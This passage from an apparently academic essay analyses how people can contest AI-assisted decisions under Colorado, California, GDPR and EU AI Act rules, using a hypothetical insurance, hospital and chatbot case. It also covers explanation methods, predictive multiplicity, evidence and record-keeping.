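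The landlord must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the decision, it must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to ask for more information, including the software's name and developer and the types and sources of data it used. The landlord can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The August draft would also have required it to disclose the score and the principal reasons for the higher deposit. Mondaq notes that the October draft removed the separate requirement to give principal reasons.

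The tenant can then ask how to see and correct the personal data behind the decision. If her rental history wrongly includes an eviction, she can ask to have it removed. She cannot demand a correction of the score of 82, because the right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. This makes some sense, since a score is an estimate and no record contains its true value. But the Act does not expressly require the landlord to rerun the software after the eviction is removed, so she should also ask for "meaningful human review" to get her deposit reduced.

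The Act's definition of that term requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and she must not "default to the system output". She also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. But the definition sets no standard for judging the decision itself, so a careful reviewer could still uphold the double deposit.

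Companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general's department adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the relevant factors include potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence. Under the October draft, review was also presumed reasonable if a decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as shelter or required medical care. Companies had 45 days to finish a review under that draft, which is far too long for someone about to lose her home.

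Developers and deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If the landlord ignores the tenant's request, the tenant can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the landlord for breaking the Act. She can still bring any claim she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and objects that this is too vague for businesses to rely on. The plan should also worry the tenant, because one ignored request is unlikely to qualify.

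Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the earlier law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after the rules are adopted, to seek an injunction against the new Act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out that companies must still comply from 1 January, even if the attorney general cannot yet enforce the Act.

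### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law. California's rules apply only if software "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The manager who reads an AI ranking could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's. California's rules also exclude insurance, public benefits and many smaller businesses.

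California gives more rights to the people it does cover, who can find out what the output was and how the system used their information to produce it. The business must also let them either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, although there are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions tools.

California's test gives companies a reason to involve a competent human from the start, which may help people more than a review several weeks later. But a company that believes it has passed the test does not have to notify anyone, so a job applicant cannot easily discover that the human involvement was a formality.

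### The three outputs under each rule

The table applies these rules to the invented case, as if the family lived in each place in turn.

| Rule | Prediction of 17 days | Fall-risk score | Answer about two medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covered | Covered only if the clinician in effect lets the score decide | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Possibly covered from December 2027 if the insurer is a public body | Probably not covered | Not covered |
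| Colorado | Insurer exempt | Hospital exempt | Not covered |
| California | Probably not covered | Not covered if the clinician uses her own judgement | Not covered |

The insurer's prediction has the best chance of counting as a decision under the GDPR. An employee confirms the date when payment ends but rarely departs from the software, and the end of payment changes what the mother can claim under her policy. If an outside vendor runs the software, the SCHUFA judgment also gives her an argument against the vendor. The AI Act's list is less helpful because its entry on health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, not when to stop paying for care. An insurer that acts for the state might come under the entry on public benefits instead.

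Whether Article 22 applies to the fall-risk score depends on how the clinician uses it. If the clinician examines the mother and weighs the score against what she finds, she makes the decision herself. If the clinician follows the score every time, the mother could argue that the software decides, but she would have trouble proving it because she does not see the clinician at work. Article 86 probably does not help the mother either. If the tool is high-risk at all, it is likely because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk for that reason.

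Colorado's result is the most surprising, since the Act names both insurance and health care. But it treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate state law on their use of algorithms. It also exempts most decisions by organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including health insurers and nearly all hospitals. Unless a hospital uses software to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, it only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. The mother would have to use the ordinary insurance appeal, which is available whether or not software was involved.

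### Advice that people act on themselves

None of these rules gives the daughter a right to have the chatbot's answer reviewed. Colorado's Act excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision and that an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. The company behind a general chatbot can meet much of this by writing suitable terms. The exclusion should not protect an employer who uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants, because the employer then intends it for use in a consequential decision. Even without the exclusion, the daughter would have no right of review, because she asks about the medicines and decides what to do herself, so no organisation has made a decision about her mother.

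The main argument for leaving advice out of a right to review is that people are free to ignore it. The insurer imposes a result when it stops paying, while a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. The argument from fair procedure has little force here because the chatbot's developer is not exercising official power over the mother. A reviewer would also have no decision to revoke. The reviewer could tell the daughter the answer was wrong, but a pharmacist could do that sooner. Review might also mean company staff reading private conversations about illness, which many users could reasonably find worse than having no right to review.

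But the freedom to ignore an answer is little use to someone who cannot tell that it is wrong. A daughter who can ring a pharmacist can easily check, but some people ask a chatbot because the surgery is closed or they cannot afford an appointment, and they may have no second source. The argument also depends on the same person reading the answer and bearing the consequences. In the invented case, the mother takes the tablets, and she cannot choose to ignore the chatbot's advice if nobody tells her about it.

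The gap could also let organisations discourage people without refusing them. Suppose a landlord's chatbot tells a woman that her income is too low for a flat, and she does not apply. If the chatbot is wrong, she has missed a chance to rent the flat, but she may have no decision to contest. She might have had more rights if software had scored her application and rejected it.

These objections make a good case for holding an organisation responsible when it gives advice about its own decisions, since it controls the outcome and has the correct information, but they do not justify a human review of every chatbot answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's advice. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly replied that passengers could claim the discount after booking. Air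 Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

When a general chatbot misleads someone, there is no policy or fare for a company to honour, so that person would need another basis for a claim, perhaps product liability. Courts have been reluctant to treat bad information as a defective product. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper defective. An American appeals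 court had similarly ruled in 1991 against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia.

A new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, but its preamble excludes information as such. A claimant would therefore have to persuade a court that a dangerous answer was a defect in the chatbot, not just false information it delivered. She could point out that a chatbot composes its answer for one person and the circumstances she describes, unlike a newspaper, which prints the same column for everyone.

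Consumer law deals mainly with how companies describe their products. Colorado's Act leaves existing consumer protection and product liability claims intact. The state's separate Chatbot Safety Act, also in force from January 2027, bans presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The ban may make users more cautious, but a chatbot that a company describes honestly can still give the daughter a wrong answer.

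Professional law offers more ways to challenge a recommendation made to a professional than advice given directly to the user. If the clinician relies carelessly on the fall-risk score and the mother falls, the mother may have a negligence claim, and she can complain to the hospital or to the body that licenses the clinician. These routes exist whether or not an AI law covers the score. A chatbot has no licence, so no licensing body can discipline it for bad advice. A negligence claim, like a product liability claim, usually leads to compensation after an injury rather than a corrected answer beforehand. But if the daughter rings a pharmacist before her mother takes anything, she gets an answer from someone with a professional duty of care.

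## What evidence can show that an output is wrong

A decision that relies on software can be wrong in several ways, and each calls for different evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish these errors by comparing an organisation's actual decision with two decisions that its own aims and rules would have required.

### Three versions of the same decision

We can fit the mother's case to their account by treating her 17-day prediction as a yes-or-no question about whether she will still need care after day 17. The answer, y, is 1 if she will and 0 if she will not, and nobody knows it when the insurer decides.

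- The normatively correct decision is d* = y. The insurer keeps paying if she will in fact need care.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for her true features, p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features needs more care, and τ is the insurer's threshold.
- The actual decision, as before, is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. It uses the fitted model p̂ and the recorded features x̃ in place of p and x.

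"Normatively" here means judged by the organisation's own aim, such as paying for everyone who needs care. Someone who thinks the aim is unjust needs a different argument.

Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, and 60 per cent of patients with the mother's true features need care after day 17. The epistemically correct decision is to keep paying. But her record wrongly puts her on the ground floor, so the software estimates her probability as 40 per cent and the insurer stops paying. That decision is epistemically incorrect even if she recovers quickly and doesn't need the extra days. An epistemically correct decision can also turn out to be normatively incorrect.

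Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it differs from d* and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). They add two weaker levels for errors that may affect only people similar to the person the decision concerns.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges her actual situation | A relevant fact the model never saw |
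| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one her true features support | Wrong input data; conflicting predictions from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for her or for someone with similar features | Counterfactual explanations; Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for her or for someone with similar features | LIME |

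If the record is accurate, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, and a somewhere contestable decision implies that the model is somewhere inaccurate. The reverse implications do not hold, so showing only that the model makes errors in nearby cases does not prove that it was wrong about the person challenging the decision.

### Why explaining the model is not enough

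LIME, Anchors and counterfactual explanations, in the lower half of the table, are standard tools for explaining a model. LIME makes many small changes to a person's features, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. Anchors searches for a rule, such as "little in the current account and a long loan", under which the model almost always gives the same decision.

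People usually find fault with such explanations by comparing them with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately overfitted model on a public set of 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382, all else unchanged. LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make a borrower safer, so something is wrong with the model. But the mistake could be either the refusal or the approval, and a bank could remove the inconsistency by refusing both loans.

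One of their counterexamples, with one value slightly adjusted here, shows this. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The bank's threshold is 0.5, so it should approve applicants with x above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75.

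An applicant at x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the bank refuses her. According to a counterfactual explanation, the bank would have approved her at x = 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. She correctly objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. But their true probabilities of repayment are 0.2 and 0.26, so the bank should refuse both, and the error she has found is the approval at 0.26.

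LIME can mislead in a similar way. Near x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. The model still correctly approves an applicant at x = 0.6, estimating her probability at 0.8 when it is actually 0.6.

The counterexample for Anchors is less convincing because the common-sense rule that is supposed to conflict with the model doesn't cover the person in the example. If a correct rule did cover her and showed that people like her should be approved, a refusal would be wrong about her as well as her neighbours. But she wouldn't need Anchors to prove it, because the refusal would already contradict the rule.

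Freiesleben and colleagues consider errors on nearby cases a very weak signal, because most models make some. That seems a good reason not to reverse a decision automatically. But if an explanation shows that a bank's model gives people a better result for asking to borrow more, a member of staff should at least read the file. Such an explanation could therefore meet Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review.

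Huang and Grote are similarly pessimistic about counterfactual explanations after considering which mistakes they reveal. Aisha, whose bank overstated her debts, would discover the error if the explanation happened to mention her debt-to-income ratio. But if the bank told her, just as truthfully, that a larger deposit would have helped, she would not discover it. Yaojun's explanation might correctly cite his vegan diet, but it could not reveal that his thalassaemia makes the pattern irrelevant, because the model has no information about the condition.

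Counterfactual explanations are most useful for exposing discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Huang and Grote think a rejected applicant could have enough grounds to demand a new decision if the company learns that it would have interviewed her had she been white. But the right explanation is hard to find. A model might reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out such effects, someone must test every combination of features that should not count. Three features have 7 combinations and ten have 1,023. A company that chooses which explanations to provide can also leave out the damaging ones, a practice known as explanation hacking.

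### When equally good models disagree

Equally good models can disagree about the same person. This disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, gives more direct evidence about an individual decision. Suppose an auditor trains 20 models using the insurer's process, varying arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and that, given the mother's data, 7 models approve further care and 13 refuse it.

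Either approval or refusal is the epistemically correct decision. If it is approval, the 13 models that refuse are wrong. If it is refusal, the 7 that approve are wrong. So at least 7 of the 20 are wrong about her, whichever case holds. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general version:

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

The probabilities range over the models the selection process could have produced. The auditor's estimate of the bound is min(7/20, 13/20) = min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35.

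This figure means that a model drawn at random from the selection process has an estimated chance of at least 35 per cent of deciding the mother's case wrongly. It is not the chance that the insurer wrongly refused her. The insurer has already drawn its model, which refused her, and that decision is right only if refusal is epistemically correct. The bound does not show how likely that is. It would also be 0.35 if 13 models approved and the insurer happened to use one of the 7 that refused, although she would then have a much better argument for reversal.

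The bound cannot exceed 0.5, so it cannot by itself show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity as evidence that can justify overturning a decision, but it seems better suited to triggering a review. Frohnapfel and colleagues, who call the same calculation a "conflict ratio", recommend human oversight where the ratio is high.

The proof assumes that the recorded data are accurate and that the insurer has no good reason to prefer its own model. A low figure also gives little reassurance, because all 20 models could agree and be wrong, for example if they were trained on data from years when hospitals sent people home too soon. Small samples of models also tend to understate the bound. If the possible models split evenly over a patient and an auditor trains only two, those two will agree half the time, and the estimate will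 then be zero.

The variety of the models matters more than their number. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were ambiguous. They missed much of the disagreement when they trained 10,000 models on one fixed dataset, but came close to the true amount with 200 models trained on random resamples of the data. On COMPAS, a well-known dataset about reoffending, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for about 48 per cent of people, compared with 52 per cent for a complete set of more than two million models. An organisation could therefore check a decision by storing a fairly small number of alternative models.

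Models sometimes disagree less often. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of people, and two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold. The researchers had required every model to treat demographic groups similarly and to lower a prisoner's risk score when the prisoner made progress in rehabilitation, which may have made the models more alike.

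Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", because a prisoner gets the benefit of the doubt without having to discover that the models disagree. The method reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43 per cent under their basic scoring model to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. An insurer could likewise pay for the longest stay that any of its equally good models predicts. It would pay for more unnecessary days, but fewer patients would have to challenge a date that depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

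Predictive multiplicity is weaker evidence against a decision when a professional uses the output as a recommendation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The researchers randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models supplied the score that admissions officers saw. The models placed over 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also read essays and references, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off. A patient who learns that another model would have scored her fall risk differently therefore still has to ask whether her clinician would have acted differently.

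### Wrong data and missing facts

Wrong input data give the clearest grounds for reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the original decision is epistemically contestable if the mother proves that she lives up two flights of stairs and the insurer's own model approves further care once someone corrects the entry. Their proof makes the strong assumption that the model is right, but the insurer would find this awkward to deny because it relied on the model to stop her payments.

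The errors can be hard for the affected person to see. Freiesleben and colleagues mention duplicate entries in a credit history and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. They therefore recommend showing people the data an organisation used and allowing "what-if" queries, which let a person change an input and see the new output. These queries also show whether a mistake affected the output. If the system still predicts 17 days with the corrected address, the mother should have the record corrected, but she needs other evidence to change the date.

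Sometimes every entry is correct but the model lacks a relevant fact. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "overruling evidence". A student whose work is flagged by cheating-detection software might produce early drafts, handwritten notes or a document's version history. The mother's therapist might have recorded dizzy spells that the insurer's software has no field for. The decision may then be epistemically correct for the features the model used, but incorrect once someone adds the missing fact.

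A theorem supports this. If an organisation has the best possible model for the original features and the best possible model for an expanded set, the expanded set leads to no more normatively incorrect decisions on average. This guarantee about the number of errors holds for a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds give one kind of error more weight than the other, and the guarantee then applies to the weighted total of errors. Because the guarantee only covers the average, an extra fact can still make a particular decision worse.

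In practice, nobody has a model that includes every fact a person might raise, so the mother has to persuade someone that dizzy spells lengthen recovery, and that person has to judge by how much. The theorem also assumes that the organisation learns the new feature for everyone, whether or not it helps them, but the mother has no reason to volunteer facts that would shorten her stay. A reviewer can reduce this problem by reading the therapist's full notes rather than only the page she sends. Freiesleben and colleagues think reviewers should be especially open to new facts when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person.

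### The case for limited queries, and its costs

Huang and Grote want people to choose the counterfactuals they receive by asking a model a limited number of "what if" questions about their own cases. This would make it harder for an organisation to select only the explanations that suit it. Kyle Behm, the job applicant rejected after personality tests, could have checked whether he would have got an interview with a better test score, and then whether he would have got one if he were of a different race. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest similar access, mainly so that people can test how the model responds to corrected data.

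The limit on queries makes it harder to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. But a person can waste the few queries she has, so Huang and Grote suggest testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries across different kinds of feature. A summary of the features that matter most on average would help, as would a case worker who has seen similar disputes.

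Organisations worry that people will use the answers to manipulate the system. An applicant who learns that a model favours a certain job title could adopt it before applying again. Huang and Grote add that privileged people can do this more easily, so queries could increase inequality. The risk is real when nobody checks a claim, but much smaller when a person must prove it before it can change the decision. The mother can ask what the model would predict for a patient who lives upstairs, but the answer helps her only if she actually lives upstairs.

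Trade secrets are a harder objection. Someone with people's complete data and repeated access to a model may be able to work out how the company built it. Having a case worker bound by confidentiality run the queries could limit this risk, but the company would have to trust the case worker, and the affected person would see less for herself.

The cost to an organisation of supporting challenges depends on the evidence it accepts. Asking people to confirm their records, as Huang and Grote suggest for Aisha's bank, is cheap. Training alternative models costs more, particularly if each has to meet the same fairness standards as the original. Considering new facts is probably the most expensive, because staff have to read what people send. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if an organisation cannot afford to support challenges, it is questionable whether it should automate the decision.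 This is persuasive for a decision that ends someone's nursing care, but excessive for one that costs a person a few pounds and that they can easily reverse.

### Whether deployers will honour their own aims

Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the organisation's own aims because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation, not in court, so a person has to persuade the organisation that decided against her. This approach works well if both sides want the same thing. For example, a bank that mistakenly refuses a reliable borrower loses the interest she would have paid, so it should welcome proof of the mistake.

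An insurer that stops paying too early saves money. It may say it aims to cover all necessary care, but the mother bears most of the burden when it doesn't. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial and leave them for future work. Huang and Grote treat conflict as normal, because an organisation that admits an error may lose trust or face a legal claim, and so has a reason to hide it. These arguments rest on incentives rather than observed behaviour, but they make it unwise to assume good faith.

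The insurer also chooses the threshold. Suppose it raises τ from 0.5 to 0.9, so that it keeps paying only if more than 90 per cent of similar patients would need further care. The mother, whose true probability of needing further care is 60 per cent, no longer has an epistemic complaint, because stopping her payments is correct under the new threshold. She would have to challenge the threshold itself, using a standard the insurer did not write, such as a legal right to medically necessary care.

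Some evidence is harder to get without the insurer's cooperation. The mother can prove where she lives with a tenancy agreement, and the hospital holds her therapist's notes. But outsiders usually can't see predictive multiplicity. The insurer could train its comparison models on identical data, and Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments suggest this would hide much of the conflict between models. It could also claim a special reason to prefer its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the comparison models at random and without regard to the person's data. An outside auditor would have to check that the insurer had done so.

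### Evidence against a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's written answer has no threshold, and no institution has committed to a decision. The three kinds of evidence still have counterparts, but some are more useful than others. Suppose the chatbot tells the daughter that her mother's two medicines are safe to take together.

The argument about conflicting models also applies when the daughter asks the chatbot the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. If it answers "safe" 13 times and "unsafe" 7 times, at least 7 of the 20 answers are wrong, whichever is correct. She doesn't need to ask 20 times, because two contradictory answers are enough to show that she should not rely on either.

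Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured this kind of inconsistency in 16 language models. They asked the questions on a medical test again with the multiple-choice options in a different order. Each model's overall accuracy barely changed, but five of the six models they highlight changed their answers to at least half of the questions. These were fairly small models released by 2024 that got only about 28 to 35 per cent of the questions right, so the rates do not describe current chatbots. People also usually ask chatbots open questions, which the study did not test.

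A consistent answer can still be wrong. When asked about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, one model chose the antibiotic tetracycline every time, despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy. Ganesh and colleagues also tested several automatic methods for detecting false answers and found that they mostly measured consistency, not correctness. They conclude that persistent errors may need checking against an outside source. Connecting a model to a searchable collection of documents reduced errors overall, but rewording a question sometimes retrieved different documents and changed the answer.

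Asking a second chatbot gives only limited evidence about whether the first is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The daughter should therefore treat disagreement between chatbots as a warning, but should not treat agreement as confirmation. She also cannot calculate a bound from their answers, because different companies' chatbots are not random draws from one selection process.

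Wrong input is easier to find here than in the insurer's case because the daughter typed the question herself. She can check whether she confused two similar drug names or entered the wrong dose. She can also ask as many what-if questions as she likes, for instance by adding that her mother has weak kidneys. If the answer changes, that detail may matter. But the argument from corrected data depended on the model being right, and she has no comparable reason to trust the chatbot's second answer.

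The most useful evidence is likely to be a fact the chatbot never had. People often do not know which facts to give. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026), which describes a system for advising pharmacy customers, points out that someone with coeliac disease is unlikely to call it a "severe malabsorption disorder", a term that might appear in a list of contraindications. The system therefore has to translate customers' words and ask follow-up questions. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), on a psychiatric chatbot, concludes that most questions about drug interactions depend heavily on context and should go to a clinician.

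An answer can also be doubtful because the chatbot did not ask for information it needed. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) describes a test of advice on non-prescription medicines that checks whether models approve doses that break the dosing rules and, separately, whether they give a definite answer when the question leaves out necessary information. By that standard, an unqualified "yes, they are safe together" is a poor answer to someone who has not mentioned her mother's kidneys or four other drugs, even if it is true. The daughter can notice the omission without medical training if she knows that those details matter.

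## The information and records a challenge needs

Most evidence against an output survives only if someone saves it. The mother can prove today that she lives up two flights of stairs, but she also needs to show that the insurer's software listed her as living on the ground floor when it predicted 17 days. The insurer may have overwritten that entry. Her daughter has a similar problem if she remembers that a chatbot called two medicines safe but can't remember exactly what she asked it.

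### What a usable record contains

A log is a stored record of what a system received, which version ran, what it produced and what people did next. The table divides this record into eight items and, for each item, gives a challenge that fails without it.

| What to keep | A challenge that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, and where each came from | The mother says the software used a wrong entry about her home. The insurer has since corrected it, so nobody can show what the software received or who made the mistake. |
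| Model and version | She says the insurer's own software would have predicted a longer stay from the right entry. The insurer has replaced the model, and a test on the new one proves little about the old one. |
| Instructions and settings | A patient who fell says the hospital had just raised the score at which staff fit a bed alarm. Nobody kept the old threshold. |
| Retrieved documents | The daughter says the chatbot relied on a web page about a different dose. The page has changed since. |
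| The output as shown | The mother says the insurer's employee saw "17 days" with no sign of how uncertain the figure was. The insurer stored the number but not what appeared on the screen. |
| The time | She says the insurer ignored her therapist's note. Nobody can tell whether the note arrived before the decision. |
| Who saw it | She says no clinician looked at her case. The log names only a department. |
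| What they did, and why | She says the employee just accepted the prediction. The log contains the word "approved" and no reason. |

Software logs tend to be weakest on the last two items. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says they typically record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check the output. It proposes also recording when responsibility passes between software and staff, what checks people made, how they corrected problems and who was responsible for the final decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when the real evidence is a named reviewer, that person's authority and a record of what happened.

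A reason that an employee typed at the time of the decision is better evidence than one the insurer writes after a complaint, but staff can paste the same phrase into every file. Timestamps can reveal this, because an employee who confirmed 300 end dates in an hour did not read 300 files, whatever reasons she gave. Such speed would also support the argument that the software in effect made the decisions, which could bring them under Article 22 of the GDPR. The mother cannot see the other 299 cases, so a regulator or court would have to look for the pattern.

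### Reviewing the whole process

Even if the mother's file includes a complete log of the prediction about her, it might not show why the prediction was wrong. Suppose developers trained the software on how long earlier patients stayed in rehabilitation. If many of those patients left because their insurers stopped paying, the software learned to predict when payment tends to end, which may be well before people recover.

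Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should therefore keep records of the whole decision process, including the human parts. They call a process "reviewable" if its records let someone assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They divide it into four stages:

- **Commissioning** covers why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it considered and what it bought. The insurer's board minutes might show that it wanted shorter stays.
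- **Model building** covers the choice of data and how developers trained and tested the model. These records would include the decision to treat past stays as a measure of need.
- **Decision-making** covers staff training, each use of the system and the consequences, such as how many patients went back to hospital after payment ended.
- **Investigation** covers audits, what the organisation changed as a result, and what it disclosed to outsiders.

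The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts generally examine how a public body reached a decision, not whether the outcome was right. An official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, must not rely on factual mistakes, and cannot hand the whole decision to someone else. A judge can check much of this without understanding a model's calculations, by looking at which factors the developers chose, what data staff entered and how they used the output. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this method so that a reviewer can apply whatever standard governs the case, and do not want to impose public-sector standards on private companies.

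Cobbe and colleagues stress that records of use must describe what actually happens, since daily practice often differs from the manual. An insurer's written procedure might tell employees to read the therapist's notes, while their workload makes that impossible. Organisations sometimes hide such facts, but Cobbe and colleagues point out that often nobody thought to record them.

Reviewability suits regulators and courts better than patients. Cobbe and colleagues intend this, because they object to making people study the models used to make decisions about them. But the mother benefits only if someone with access to the records decides to check them. The framework also leaves organisations to work out which records are appropriate, and an organisation that fears challenges has a reason to keep few records.

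### What a company must explain: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European law lets people obtain some of this information themselves. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 15 of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrets entitled it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her.

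The agency had told CK her score and said it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. This information suggested her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced, and the judges asked an expert what information she needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

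The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

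That last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation. As Aisha's case showed, such an explanation can be true and still leave a data error hidden, so someone in her position should also use the separate right to a copy of her personal data. The court confirmed that this right lets people check that their data are correct, and that it covers a profile the company itself generated.

The words "actually applied" matter most for record-keeping. The agency has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the score the agency sent CK. A general description of its method is not enough. The court did not order companies to keep logs, but a company that no longer knows which data and which version of its system it used will struggle to give an honest explanation.

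The court ruled that a company cannot refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret, but that the company does not have to disclose everything to the person who asks. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data. The court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

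This is a sensible compromise, because a judge who sees the method can check whether the company's explanation is true, which CK could not do. But *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still have no right to get the protected information directly. They have to start a case, and CK's case had continued for more than five years after her first court victory. The judgment also covers only automated decisions, so a patient cannot rely on it if a clinician properly weighs the fall-risk score.

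### The AI Act's logs and who may see them

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor how it operates in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty, and also requires them to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

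The Act sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the Act has no such list for any other Annex III system. When a bank scores Aisha's creditworthiness, for example, the Act does not expressly require the log to include the debt figure used in the score.

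A technical standard could fill this gap. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. The law leaves the detail to this standard, but Mahale found that the Commission's request for it only requires coverage of the elements already in Article 12. The drafters may still add useful requirements.

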